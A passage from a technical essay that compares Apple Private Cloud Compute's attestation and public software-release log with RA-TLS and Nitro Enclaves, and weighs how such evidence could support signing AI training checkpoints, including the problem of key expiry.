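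Apple inspects a node's components during manufacture and checks them again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. Before the node enters service, Apple issues a certificate for keys rooted in its Secure Enclave. An attacker with an ordinary Mac can't get such a certificate, even if its chip is genuine. Apple (2026) also published a SOC 3 report, a public summary of an audit, on the system that provisions the nodes. It covers the year to April 2026.

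Before a request leaves the device, the following happens:

1. The device obtains attestations from a group of candidate nodes. Each contains a node's public key and the measurements of its software.
2. The device checks that the certificates lead back to Apple.
3. It looks for the measurements in a public log of PCC software releases.
4. It encrypts the request with a fresh key, and encrypts that key separately to each node that passed.

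A node that fails any check never receives a key it can use. Apple can't give one user a special version of the software and then remove that release from the log without detection.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download the binaries for each release and run them on a Mac. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the code that validates attestations, as AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports. Researchers have to study the binaries of the rest.

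PCC nodes refuse to run any code that Apple hasn't signed, and Apple says this also ensures that the attestation covers all of a node's code. A checkpoint signer that refused to start until it had matched every program against a measured list would close much of the gap in the attestation evidence left by containers downloaded after boot.

Checkpoint signing could also use a log of software releases like Apple's. A developer could log the training image's measurement before the run, along with the image itself or an auditor's approval of it. The verifier would then have an expected value that the developer couldn't change after seeing the results. Apple can take up to 90 days to publish the binaries behind a log entry, so a device may encrypt a request to software that no outsider has examined. The same delay would matter little to someone verifying an old checkpoint, because the binaries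 would already be public.

PCC's division of roles wouldn't carry over to checkpoint signing. Apple designs the chips, certifies the nodes, runs the data centres and writes the software. A user who mainly worries about a rogue employee or a hacker gains a lot from this arrangement, and the public log would expose some kinds of misconduct by Apple itself. But if a verifier suspected a developer in Apple's position, every signature in the chain would come from that developer. Apple also avoids having to join separate CPU and GPU reports, because its chips contain both processors, while most developers have to combine evidence from two companies.

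### Evidence that is meant to expire

| | RA-TLS | Nitro Enclaves | Apple PCC | Checkpoint signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the key originates | In the SGX enclave, at each start | In the Nitro Enclave | In the node's Secure Enclave | In the confidential VM, after boot |
| What ties it to the software | Its hash in the report data | The key or its record in the signed document | The node's attestation | The hash of its record in the report data |
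| Who certifies the chain | Intel | AWS | Apple | AMD or Intel, and NVIDIA for the GPUs |
| Evidence of freshness | Timestamps, and new keys at each start | A nonce, a timestamp and a short-lived certificate | Periodic replacement of the node's key | Log entries, timestamps and later reports |
| Who can audit the software | Anyone, if the operator publishes the source | Anyone for the enclave's code, if the customer publishes it, but not for AWS's hypervisor | Anyone for the binaries and some of the source | Often only an auditor who has seen the source |

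Gu, Chen and colleagues classify bindings by whether they remain usable for one session, until the next periodic renewal, or for a long time, and they put both RA-TLS and PCC in the periodic group. A stolen PCC node decryption key is useless for new requests once clients stop accepting it. A checkpoint signing key that is used for a month, and whose signatures people check for years, is closer to the long-lived group.

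Nitro's certificates expire three hours after AWS issues them, according to the AWS Compute Blog. If a thief obtains the corresponding signing key, a live client that checks the expiry date will be safe by the next day. A checkpoint verifier has to accept expired certificates, so it doesn't get this protection. Checking that the certificate was valid at the time stated in the attestation document isn't enough, because a thief who forges the document can choose any timestamp within those three hours. The verifier therefore needs outside evidence, such as a public log entry, that the document existed before the certificate expired.
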